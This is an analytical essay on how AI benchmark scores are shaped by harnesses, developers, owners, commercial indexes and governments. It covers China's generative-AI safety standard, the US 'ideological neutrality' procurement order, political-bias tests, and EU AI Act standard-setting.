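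### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A model's harness can change its score as much as the questions do. ARC-AGI-3, run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar games without explaining the rules. People can solve all of the games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for Astra on the day of its release. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, Provider Adapter, which used context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

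Context management determines which parts of a long record the model can still see. After hundreds of moves, a model may lose track of which ones worked if the software drops or badly summarises its early discoveries. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", but ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% in July, so Astra led by about 32 points on the comparable figure and about 70 on the one OpenAI preferred.

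There is a reasonable case for each score. Customers who buy Astra with OpenAI's tools benefit from both, so a test without the tools would underrate the product. But part of the challenge in ARC-AGI-3 is working out what matters in a new game, and software that helps a model retain what it has learned may do some of that work for it. OpenAI influenced the outcome by designing part of the harness and choosing which score to advertise. There is no sign that it interfered with the test, since ARC Prize published both results and explained the difference.

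For SWE-bench Pro, CAIS runs every model in the same simple terminal instead of its developer's own harness. This makes scores easier to compare, although a model trained to work with its developer's tools may do worse on the benchmark than it does for customers. Any common harness suits some models better than others, so whoever chooses it has some influence over the ranking.

### OpenAI's definition of valuable work

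In its February announcement, OpenAI cited its own benchmark, GDPval, as an example of how to build a better test. Experts write its tasks privately, and trained reviewers judge each answer as a whole. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well models do economically valuable work.

It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American economic output. Within each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mostly of knowledge work. This produced 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers. The reviewers compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

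Total wages are easy to check, and using them keeps OpenAI from simply picking jobs its models do well. But they exclude unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, and they give an occupation with 100,000 workers on $200,000 a year twice the weight of one with 200,000 workers on $50,000. Most GDPval tasks have a complete brief and end with a finished document, so a model gets little credit for noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. A developer who trains for GDPval therefore has little reason to work on that skill.

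Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the initial results, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 38.8%. These results don't suggest that OpenAI designed the test to favour its own models. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 three months later, it reported a score of 70.9%. The gain may reflect general improvement at office work, training on similar tasks, or both, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

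### When the owner changes

A developer can also gain influence over a benchmark by buying a stake in its publisher. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI. Scale publishes SWE-bench Pro and runs SEAL, a group of leaderboards with secret questions. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong et al.) compares SEAL with four other tests and rates it the most private in content and among the least open about its design. Outsiders would have trouble finding out if Meta saw the questions.

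Nobody has published evidence that it did, and Meta's shares in Scale reportedly carry no votes. Google and OpenAI were reportedly cutting back their work with Scale after the deal, but they had training secrets to protect. OpenAI still recommended Scale's benchmark eight months later.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could affect many more tests. Hugging Face is the main website where researchers share models and datasets, including the files for many public benchmarks. In September 2026 The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed the $12.93 billion deal and promised to leave the site open. Nvidia sells chips to most large developers and releases its own models. As owner, it could change what the site promotes or charges for, or how the site handles data on who downloads which test. The deal was announced only a month ago, so it is too early to judge whether Nvidia will keep its promise.

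Google's Perspective API provides clearer evidence that an owner can change results, even without any apparent plan to do so. Perspective is a free online service that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. Researchers use it to grade language models because it can score thousands of outputs in minutes. RealToxicityPrompts, a well-known 2020 benchmark, gives a model the beginning of a sentence and uses Perspective to score what the model writes next.

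Google has said it will end Perspective, its toxicity-scoring service, after 2026. Researchers will then be unable to run the benchmark in its original form, and scores from a replacement grader may not be comparable with the old ones. Comparison is already a problem because Google retrains Perspective from time to time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon and colleagues took the model outputs collected by HELM, a broad set of tests run by Stanford University, and rescored them with a newer version of Perspective, which changed the models' ranking. Google had probably improved its grader, and there is no sign that it meant to help its own models.

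### Which scores developers publish

A developer can shape its public record just by choosing which benchmark results to mention. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected these choices in a dataset called Benchmarking-Cultures-25. The dataset lists every benchmark mentioned in the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers, seven Western and four Chinese, released in 2025. It sorts the benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure.

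Of the 231 benchmarks found in developers' announcements, 63.2% appeared in those of only one developer, and more than a third appeared in a single release. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, featured in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular in 16%. A customer comparing two new models would often find few results in common.

If two equally good models take ten tests and each does better on five, each developer can make its model appear to lead on everything by publishing accurate results for only the five tests its model won.

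Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench measures programming, but developers presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of mentions. Elsewhere they listed it under headings such as reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had fully or partly created, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

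Baack and colleagues could see only what developers published, so they can't say how often a company ran a test and left out a bad result. Some of the variety is legitimate, since a model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code. The researchers also report that none of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or safety. They had excluded model cards, the technical documents where developers usually put such results, so this finding shows what companies advertise rather than what they test. The data cover a single year, so the paper's claims about trends are less secure than its counts. Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company is one of the 11 developers.

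Well-publicised errors do not seem to deter developers from using a benchmark. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after that report, though some growth was likely anyway because the test was new.

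### Artificial Analysis and its index

Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model, which can correct for developers announcing only selected results, and combines the scores into a single number, the Intelligence Index. It sells subscriptions to businesses that want help choosing models, and private testing to companies that make AI products. In a January 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, the company's founders said that nobody can pay for a place on the public website. They also said they test models through accounts that don't identify the company, in case a provider serves a better version to a known tester.

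Some of Artificial Analysis's customers sell products that it ranks. As with Arena, nobody has published evidence that payment buys a better score. Commercial pressure could more easily affect Artificial Analysis's decisions about which tests count and how much.

Small changes in those rules can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 60 on office tasks and 40 on science, while model B scores 45 and 57. If the two count equally, B leads by 51 to 50. If office tasks count for 60%, A leads by 52 to 49.8.

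Version 4.0 of the index, released in January 2026, dropped AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, three of the four most popular tests in the dataset compiled by Baack and colleagues. The new version lowered the top score from 73 to about 50. Artificial Analysis had good reason to make the change, since the best models were getting nearly everything right on some of the old tests. It also added its own version of GDPval, with an AI judge in place of OpenAI's human reviewers. As a result, an index that ranks all of OpenAI's competitors now partly reflects OpenAI's choice of which work is valuable. By September 2026 the index had reached version 4.3. Artificial Analysis publishes the method for each version, but a reader who sees only that a model "scored 53" may not realise that the scale has changed.

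### Why good benchmarks are scarce

If developers' involvement raises so many doubts, other people could pay for the tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why too few do. In the model, a published score is the system's true quality plus a consistent bias and random noise. The noise is divided by B, the benchmark's validity, so halving B doubles the noise.

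A benchmark question helps to separate the best models only when its difficulty is close to what they can do, because otherwise they all get it right or all get it wrong. It also becomes less useful as developers learn to predict it. As models improve, someone has to keep writing harder questions, and few people have the expertise.

Whoever creates a good benchmark pays for this work, but most of the benefit goes to others. Buyers make better choices, regulators learn about risks and competing developers find their models' weaknesses, usually without paying. Suppose I is the amount spent on a benchmark and its validity is worth 20√I to everyone combined. The net benefit is 20√I − I. One more unit of spending adds 10/√I in value and costs 1, so spending should rise until 10/√I = 1, at I = 100.

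A producer who receives only 20% of the value maximises 4√I − I instead. An extra unit now brings in 2/√I, so the producer stops at I = 4. The table shows the result for different shares.

| Share of the value the producer receives | Spending | Value to everyone | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| 100% | 100 | 200 | 100 |

With a 20% share, the producer spends 4% of the best amount, and society gets just over a third of the possible net benefit. A public grant covering 80% of the costs would correct this, because the producer would then maximise 4√I − 0.2I and spend 100, which is the best amount.

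A developer can often capture more of a benchmark's value than a university can. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and got a difficult test that it could run whenever it liked and other companies could not. If the model is right, developers will fund benchmarks more generously than other organisations, but will want privileges that make the results harder to trust. Esposito and Zhang add that the more depends on a test's score, the more companies gain from influencing its design. Leaving out the questions they do badly on has the same effect as altering the weights.

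The mathematics follows from its assumptions, but nobody has measured the share of value that benchmark producers receive, which Esposito and Zhang list as an open question. They do provide pay data for over 1,000 professionals who do AI training and evaluation work through the company micro1. The professionals earned roughly 15% to 25% more an hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

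That fits the claim that difficult questions are expensive to write. But micro1 sells this kind of expert labour, so it benefits if people believe that experts are scarce and worth paying more. Outsiders could not check the figures because the underlying pay study was still in preparation. The data also cover training and evaluation work in general, so they can't show how much harder it has become to staff a benchmark.

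### Public or secret questions

A benchmark that is expensive to replace is worth protecting, usually by keeping its questions secret. Truong and colleagues argue for hiding a benchmark's content while publishing its design, meaning what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. Their model is the SAT, the American university admissions exam. The College Board keeps questions still in use confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

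AI tests need stronger protection than exams for people because a developer could store the questions, while a student forgets most of them. Testers have to send each question to the developer's computers to get an answer. Truong and colleagues cite GPT-4's results on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, which suggest memorisation because the model solved ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones.

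When benchmark questions are secret, outsiders have to rely on whoever holds them. Anyone could open SWE-bench Verified and see that a test required a particular function name, but FrontierMath's readers had to wait for Epoch to report errors in its problems. FrontierMath's questions were also secret from the public but not from the developer with the most to gain. Esposito and Zhang want the questions protected, the procedures open, and the organisation in charge independent of the companies it tests.

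Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which language models played the companies and other organisations. Making every benchmark secret narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks, but not on the three covering clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions.

The secret benchmarks in the simulation also weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. The clinical test mainly measured knowledge, but its secret version gave more credit for general reasoning, where the simulated developers were stronger. If a model scores 80 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge, it gets 59 on a test that gives knowledge 70% of the weight and 65 on one that weights the two equally. The higher score doesn't make the model more useful to a doctor who needs accurate medical facts.

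When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and hid only the results, the consistent pattern disappeared. The list of affected benchmarks also depended on the researchers' assumptions. The gap for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in runs that began with a test of specialist knowledge and used fixed rules instead of language models. Four of the 13 results changed direction when the researchers counted only users who cared most about safety. The simulation cannot predict how often this would happen with real benchmarks, whose true weights nobody knows.

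Truong and colleagues leave unclear whether the weights used to combine answers into a score should be secret. They count the method for combining answers as content, which they say should be secret, but they also list the scoring criteria as part of the design, which they say should be public. If the weights are secret, developers have a harder time optimizing for them, but a hospital choosing a clinical model can't tell whether a high score came from medical knowledge or general reasoning.

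## Governments that write the test: China and the United States

A government can enforce its own test by keeping a product that fails off the market or refusing to buy it. China uses its control over market access to control what chatbots tell the public about politics. Since 2025, the United States has used its buying power to demand "ideological neutrality", and it also publishes scores that rate the politics of Chinese models.

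### China's list of 31 risks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Anyone offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures gave no pass mark for the assessment, but TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set one in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the document as a clear standard for the required assessment.

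Most of the content then went into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T marks a recommended standard, so it is not binding by itself. Its force comes from the registration process it is meant to support.

Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion of state power, promoting separatism, harming the national image and spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and useless content, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice. A Western company's safety rules would include many of the 31, but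 not harm to the national image.

A provider writes its own bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130, so in a bank of 2,000 the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Testers check one set of answers by hand and another with keyword lists or classification models.

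The metric counts every failure equally. A category with 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 would contribute about 25 to a sample of 1,000. In theory, a model could fail every question in three such categories and still pass.

The 90% rule applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a provider cannot meet it just by adding a filter that deletes bad answers. The Standardization Administration of China also suggests using a bank of risky test questions to optimise the model, then testing it again. The test then becomes a training signal, and the standard does not require a held-out set of questions.

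Under TC260's 2024 document, a provider can run the assessment itself or hire a third party. If it runs the assessment in-house, three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, sign the report, and the provider submits it when it registers. If an item fails, the provider can argue that another measure achieves the same effect, and the regulator decides whether to accept the argument. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, were also questioning models directly.

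Developers helped write the national standard. Its 41 drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list does not show who proposed which threshold. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts how far China can enforce its stricter measures while developers compete fiercely.

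### Why refusing everything fails

Two more question banks test whether a model refuses the right questions. One holds at least 500 questions that it should refuse, and the other at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first bank and no more than 5% of those in the second. The test may use a random sample of 300 questions from each bank. These percentages were requirements in 2024, but the national standard gives them only in an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text only lists the kinds of question a model must refuse and requires it to answer the rest.

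A model that refuses everything passes the first half of the test but fails the second. A crude keyword filter can also fail the second half. Suppose it blocks 480 of the 500 forbidden questions, but also blocks 60 harmless questions about history or ethnic groups because they contain the same words. The refusal rate is then 96% on the forbidden questions, which is high enough, and 12% on the permitted ones, which is too high.

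To pass, a model has to tell the two banks apart reliably. Suppose it gives each question a sensitivity rating, and the ratings in each bank follow a bell curve with the same spread. A single cut-off can sort 95% of each bank correctly only if the two average ratings are at least 3.3 standard deviations apart. But the provider writes both banks, so it can widen the gap by choosing questions that are obviously forbidden or obviously harmless.

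The permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a provider can't simply train its model to refuse all political questions. The model has to discuss the political system while avoiding prohibited content, such as anything that harms the national image. This gives the provider a reason to train it to give favourable answers.

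### What experiments on Chinese models can show

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused about 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot about 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also censored more than the American ones when answering in English, so a lack of uncensored Chinese training text probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

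A high refusal rate is harder to interpret without results from other models. The testing company Promptfoo asked DeepSeek 1,156 questions in January 2025, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek refused 85% of those on subjects such as Taiwanese independence and Xi Jinping. One question was how to get round media controls in Taipei to broadcast pro-independence messages. Other models might also refuse some of these questions as requests for help breaking the law.

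Studies disagree on how much a Chinese model's answers depend on the language of the prompt. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, and found that answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. DeepSeek refused most often, while the other two gave longer answers that were sometimes entirely misleading. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing unit within the standards agency NIST, tested a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model repeated about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so both could be right.

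None of these experiments isolates the effect of the standard. Chinese developers must also obey censorship laws, and they may be more cautious than any rule requires. Researchers often try to separate deliberate controls from biased training data, but the standard affects both. A provider must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", so the state may also be a source of bias in the training data.

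Comparing models from before and after the national standard took effect doesn't show whether it changed them either, because TC260 had already set the same thresholds in 2024. Kimi K2 Thinking came out five days after the standard took effect and scored about the same in Chinese as a DeepSeek model from the previous May, but this doesn't show that the standard had no effect. A convincing test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the required data filtering and safety training and one trained without them.

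Official preferences do not explain every answer. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four models, found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly. Political training may also have effects that nobody intended. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports research by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code, a problem not among the 31 listed risks, when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Party.

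### The American neutrality clause

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and objective, and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to favour "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

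The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of a dogma. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget office's guidance, restates the principle without the example. It directs agencies to write both principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. It also exempts models obtained under free, open-source licences.

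Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, material for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can ask for more, including the vendor's own bias tests, its instructions to the model and any changes it made to comply with foreign regulations, which would include China's standard. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

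Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* says the guidance relies on disclosure and doesn't ban any particular model. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too lightly. Agencies only have to amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before extending one. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) made the rules mandatory across the department on 8 May, two months after the deadline. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

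Vought sets no metric or pass mark for neutrality, and the choice of metric can change which model ranks as more neutral. Suppose two models each answer 100 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair from the left and one from the right. Model A treats both sides equally in 80 pairs and favours the left in 20. Model B treats them equally in 50, favours the left in 25 and favours the right in 25. Model A is more neutral when measured by the share of pairs treated equally (80% to 50%), but Model B is more neutral when measured by average slant, because its biases cancel out.

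In practice, the vendor usually designs the bias test that it shows the agency. The agency can reject the evidence or ask for a different test, so two agencies could apply different standards to the same model. Compliance with the ban on "intentionally" encoded judgements is also hard to test, because a model's answers can reveal a slant but not whether anyone intended it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

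Two large developers published tests in the months after the order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. An AI grader checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones.

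It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed political bias. That is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of all answers were about politics, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased under this estimate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally good. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, ahead of Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. As a check, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade the answers, and the two graders agreed on about 92% of individual cases.

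The two tests define bias differently. A model that cheered on angry liberals and angry conservatives equally could do well on Anthropic's pairs, but OpenAI's grader would mark it down for amplifying both. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun or change the test. OpenAI described its method and gave examples but did not release the full set of prompts.

In an independent study from earlier in 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left, and they saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's. The study cannot confirm or refute the companies' results, because it used older models and measured how slanted an answer seemed, and an accurate answer can seem slanted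 to someone who dislikes the facts.

It is also unclear whether the order changed any model. Both companies had commercial reasons to look neutral, and neither published a comparison that would isolate the effect of federal purchasing. The budget office gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a vendor's bias test. Anthropic had published a similar test a month earlier, so its method may have influenced the government's guidance, but the resemblance doesn't prove it.

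### Counting Communist Party narratives

The American government does have a political metric for Chinese models. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) describes a government memo showing that the State and Commerce Departments were scoring how closely models followed Beijing's positions. The departments used a standard set of questions in Chinese and English. A State Department official said the government might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks.

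In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It included 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. According to CAISI's later Kimi evaluation, each question has "narrative flags" for Party talking points, and the score is the average percentage of these that the answer agrees with. An answer that agreed with one of five talking points would score 20%.

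NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models echoed "four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American models. The underlying percentages are small. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives figures for one of the three DeepSeek models, V3.1, which agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. On these rounded figures, V3.1 was about twice as likely as the American models to do so in English and at least four times as likely in Chinese.

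The evaluation had two strengths. It put the same questions to models from both countries, which Promptfoo's test did not. Also, DeepSeek's weights can run on a tester's own computers, so the bias appears to be part of the model rather than a filter on DeepSeek's website.

The main objection is that the test checks for only one government's narratives. A model that repeated misleading claims by American officials would not score any worse. This doesn't refute the finding about DeepSeek, but it means the score measures agreement with Beijing, not political neutrality in general. Someone also had to decide which Party claims were inaccurate or misleading, which is harder for a dispute over Taiwan's status than for a false date.

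Outsiders have trouble checking CAISI's evaluations. NIST says that some of its benchmarks are private and that it built them with universities and other federal agencies. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it checked its setup by reproducing the developer's own result on a public science test. It could not check its narratives test this way because DeepSeek publishes no score for narratives. CAISI also expanded its questions and flags before testing Kimi, so Kimi's scores are not comparable with those in the first DeepSeek report.

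The announcement also had a political purpose. The president's AI plan had ordered the evaluations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes AI models himself, accuses NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He notes that NIST's report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models. This challenges the report's framing, but political bias and weak security can be problems even without a backdoor.

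### Should governments choose the criteria?

The best argument for letting an elected government define neutrality is that someone has to define it. OpenAI and Anthropic already write the rules for their own models, and voters can't remove their staff. A government can reasonably specify what it buys with public money, and legislators, courts and journalists can challenge its choices. *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026) makes the related argument that countries now dependent on American tests need "evaluation sovereignty", because Western fairness benchmarks capture caste and religious stereotypes in India poorly.

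Officials have a personal interest in how a model describes them. A vendor that fears losing federal contracts may soften answers about the administration even if nobody asks it to, and a vague rule makes this more likely because the vendor has to guess where the limit is. Elections don't fully solve the problem, because the next administration could keep the neutrality clause and decide that different beliefs count as dogma. The order had already taken a side in a political dispute by calling DEI a dogma.

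A tester inside the government is independent of developers, but officials can still restrain it. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about CAISI, citing a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in its AI testing unit.

American free-speech law treats government purchasing differently from government regulation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". The case concerned social media, and courts have not settled how far the same protection extends to a model's answers. The order avoids a direct conflict with that ruling because it applies only to federal purchases, where the government is a customer choosing a product.

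That defence weakens if the government uses a contract to control what a company tells everyone else. In a 2013 case about HIV funding, the Court ruled that the government could not require organisations to adopt its view on prostitution to receive the money, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. A developer that retrained its only model to satisfy an agency would change the answers all its customers get. Vought's guidance lets vendors avoid this by offering customisable instructions that affect only the agency's version.

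China's rules cover services offered to the general public, and providers must register before they can lawfully offer one. Voters cannot replace the leadership that the rules protect, and although China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, its courts do not strike down laws for violating it. The Chinese standard is more precise than the American guidance, with published risks, sample sizes and pass marks. Developers therefore know what to do, but the precision doesn't help citizens who want to criticise the government, because some of the listed risks are forms of political criticism.

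## Standards bodies and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mostly leaves out details such as the sample sizes and pass marks in China's national standard for chatbots. It sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and relies on private standards bodies to turn those requirements into something an engineer can test. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but gives no figure for any of the three.

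### How a private document gains legal force

The standards bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards organisations. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Commission sends the two bodies a request, their committees write the standards, and the Commission reviews them. If it is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

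Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows the published standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can ignore the standard, but it must then show that its system complies in some other way, so most will prefer the standard. Companies also assess most high-risk systems themselves, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

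Since 1985, the EU has let companies use technical standards to show that their products meet legal requirements. Earlier standards covered matters such as the flammability of toys. The AI Act is the first law to extend this approach to fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination.

### From "appropriate" accuracy to a pass mark

Suppose a company sells software that decides which job applicants get an interview. The Act requires the software to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness. The Commission will check that the draft's wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices, that its tests are reproducible, and that its requirements concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources.

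Now suppose the test uses 1,000 past applications, 800 from native speakers of the local language and 200 from other people. Two systems give these results.

| | Native speakers judged correctly | Others judged correctly | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 92% | 72% | 88% |
| System B | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Only A passes if the standard requires 87% accuracy overall, and only B passes if it requires 80% for each group. Both rules are clear and reproducible, so the checklist gives no reason to prefer either. The committee would have to decide how much overall accuracy is worth giving up for equal treatment. Someone also has to decide what counts as a correct judgement. If a judgement is correct when it matches the decision of the recruiters who handled the old applications, a system can score well by copying their prejudices.

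A committee can avoid these choices by regulating the process. The standard might require the company to test its system on different groups, record the results and justify its own threshold, which leaves the value judgement to the company. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to work this way and that it makes an outcome harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could tick every box "and then the harm may still be there".

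### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 and added others whom colleagues had named. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

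The list is incomplete. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a figure of more than 300. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants use LinkedIn to find clients, so they may advertise the work more than civil servants do.

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that most of the experts still came from industry. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of them, citing a questionnaire sent out in March 2025 by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group. The results are on a platform that outsiders can't access.

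Companies' share of Corporate Europe Observatory's list may depend heavily on how consultants are classified. If the 24 consultants on the list had been counted as independents, companies would have made up 38% of it. Consultants may be independent or may speak for a client, and they don't have to declare publicly who pays them.

The number of participants also matters less than votes and working time. National delegations cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One anonymous expert described a meeting where seven people from different countries made much the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, though a delegation head has to present the position agreed at home. An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people there kept up with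 the work and at most five wrote the text.

EU law gives consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses a right to be represented in standard-setting, through four organisations that receive EU money but have no vote. The trade union confederation ETUC gets about €366,000 a year on average for all its standards work, including AI. Its representative called following the committee a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new timetable with strict time limits on settling comments. These limits are likely to be hardest on groups with few staff.

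These groups do have some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management. Anyone in a member country can also comment on a draft during its public enquiry, even without belonging to a national standards body.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence of corporate influence than any head count. The standard, which a Microsoft employee edited, is an international one for managing AI within an organisation. According to an expert on both the international and European committees, large American companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. But the standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own lost profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through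 it line by line to see what it could keep. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

### What the public may read

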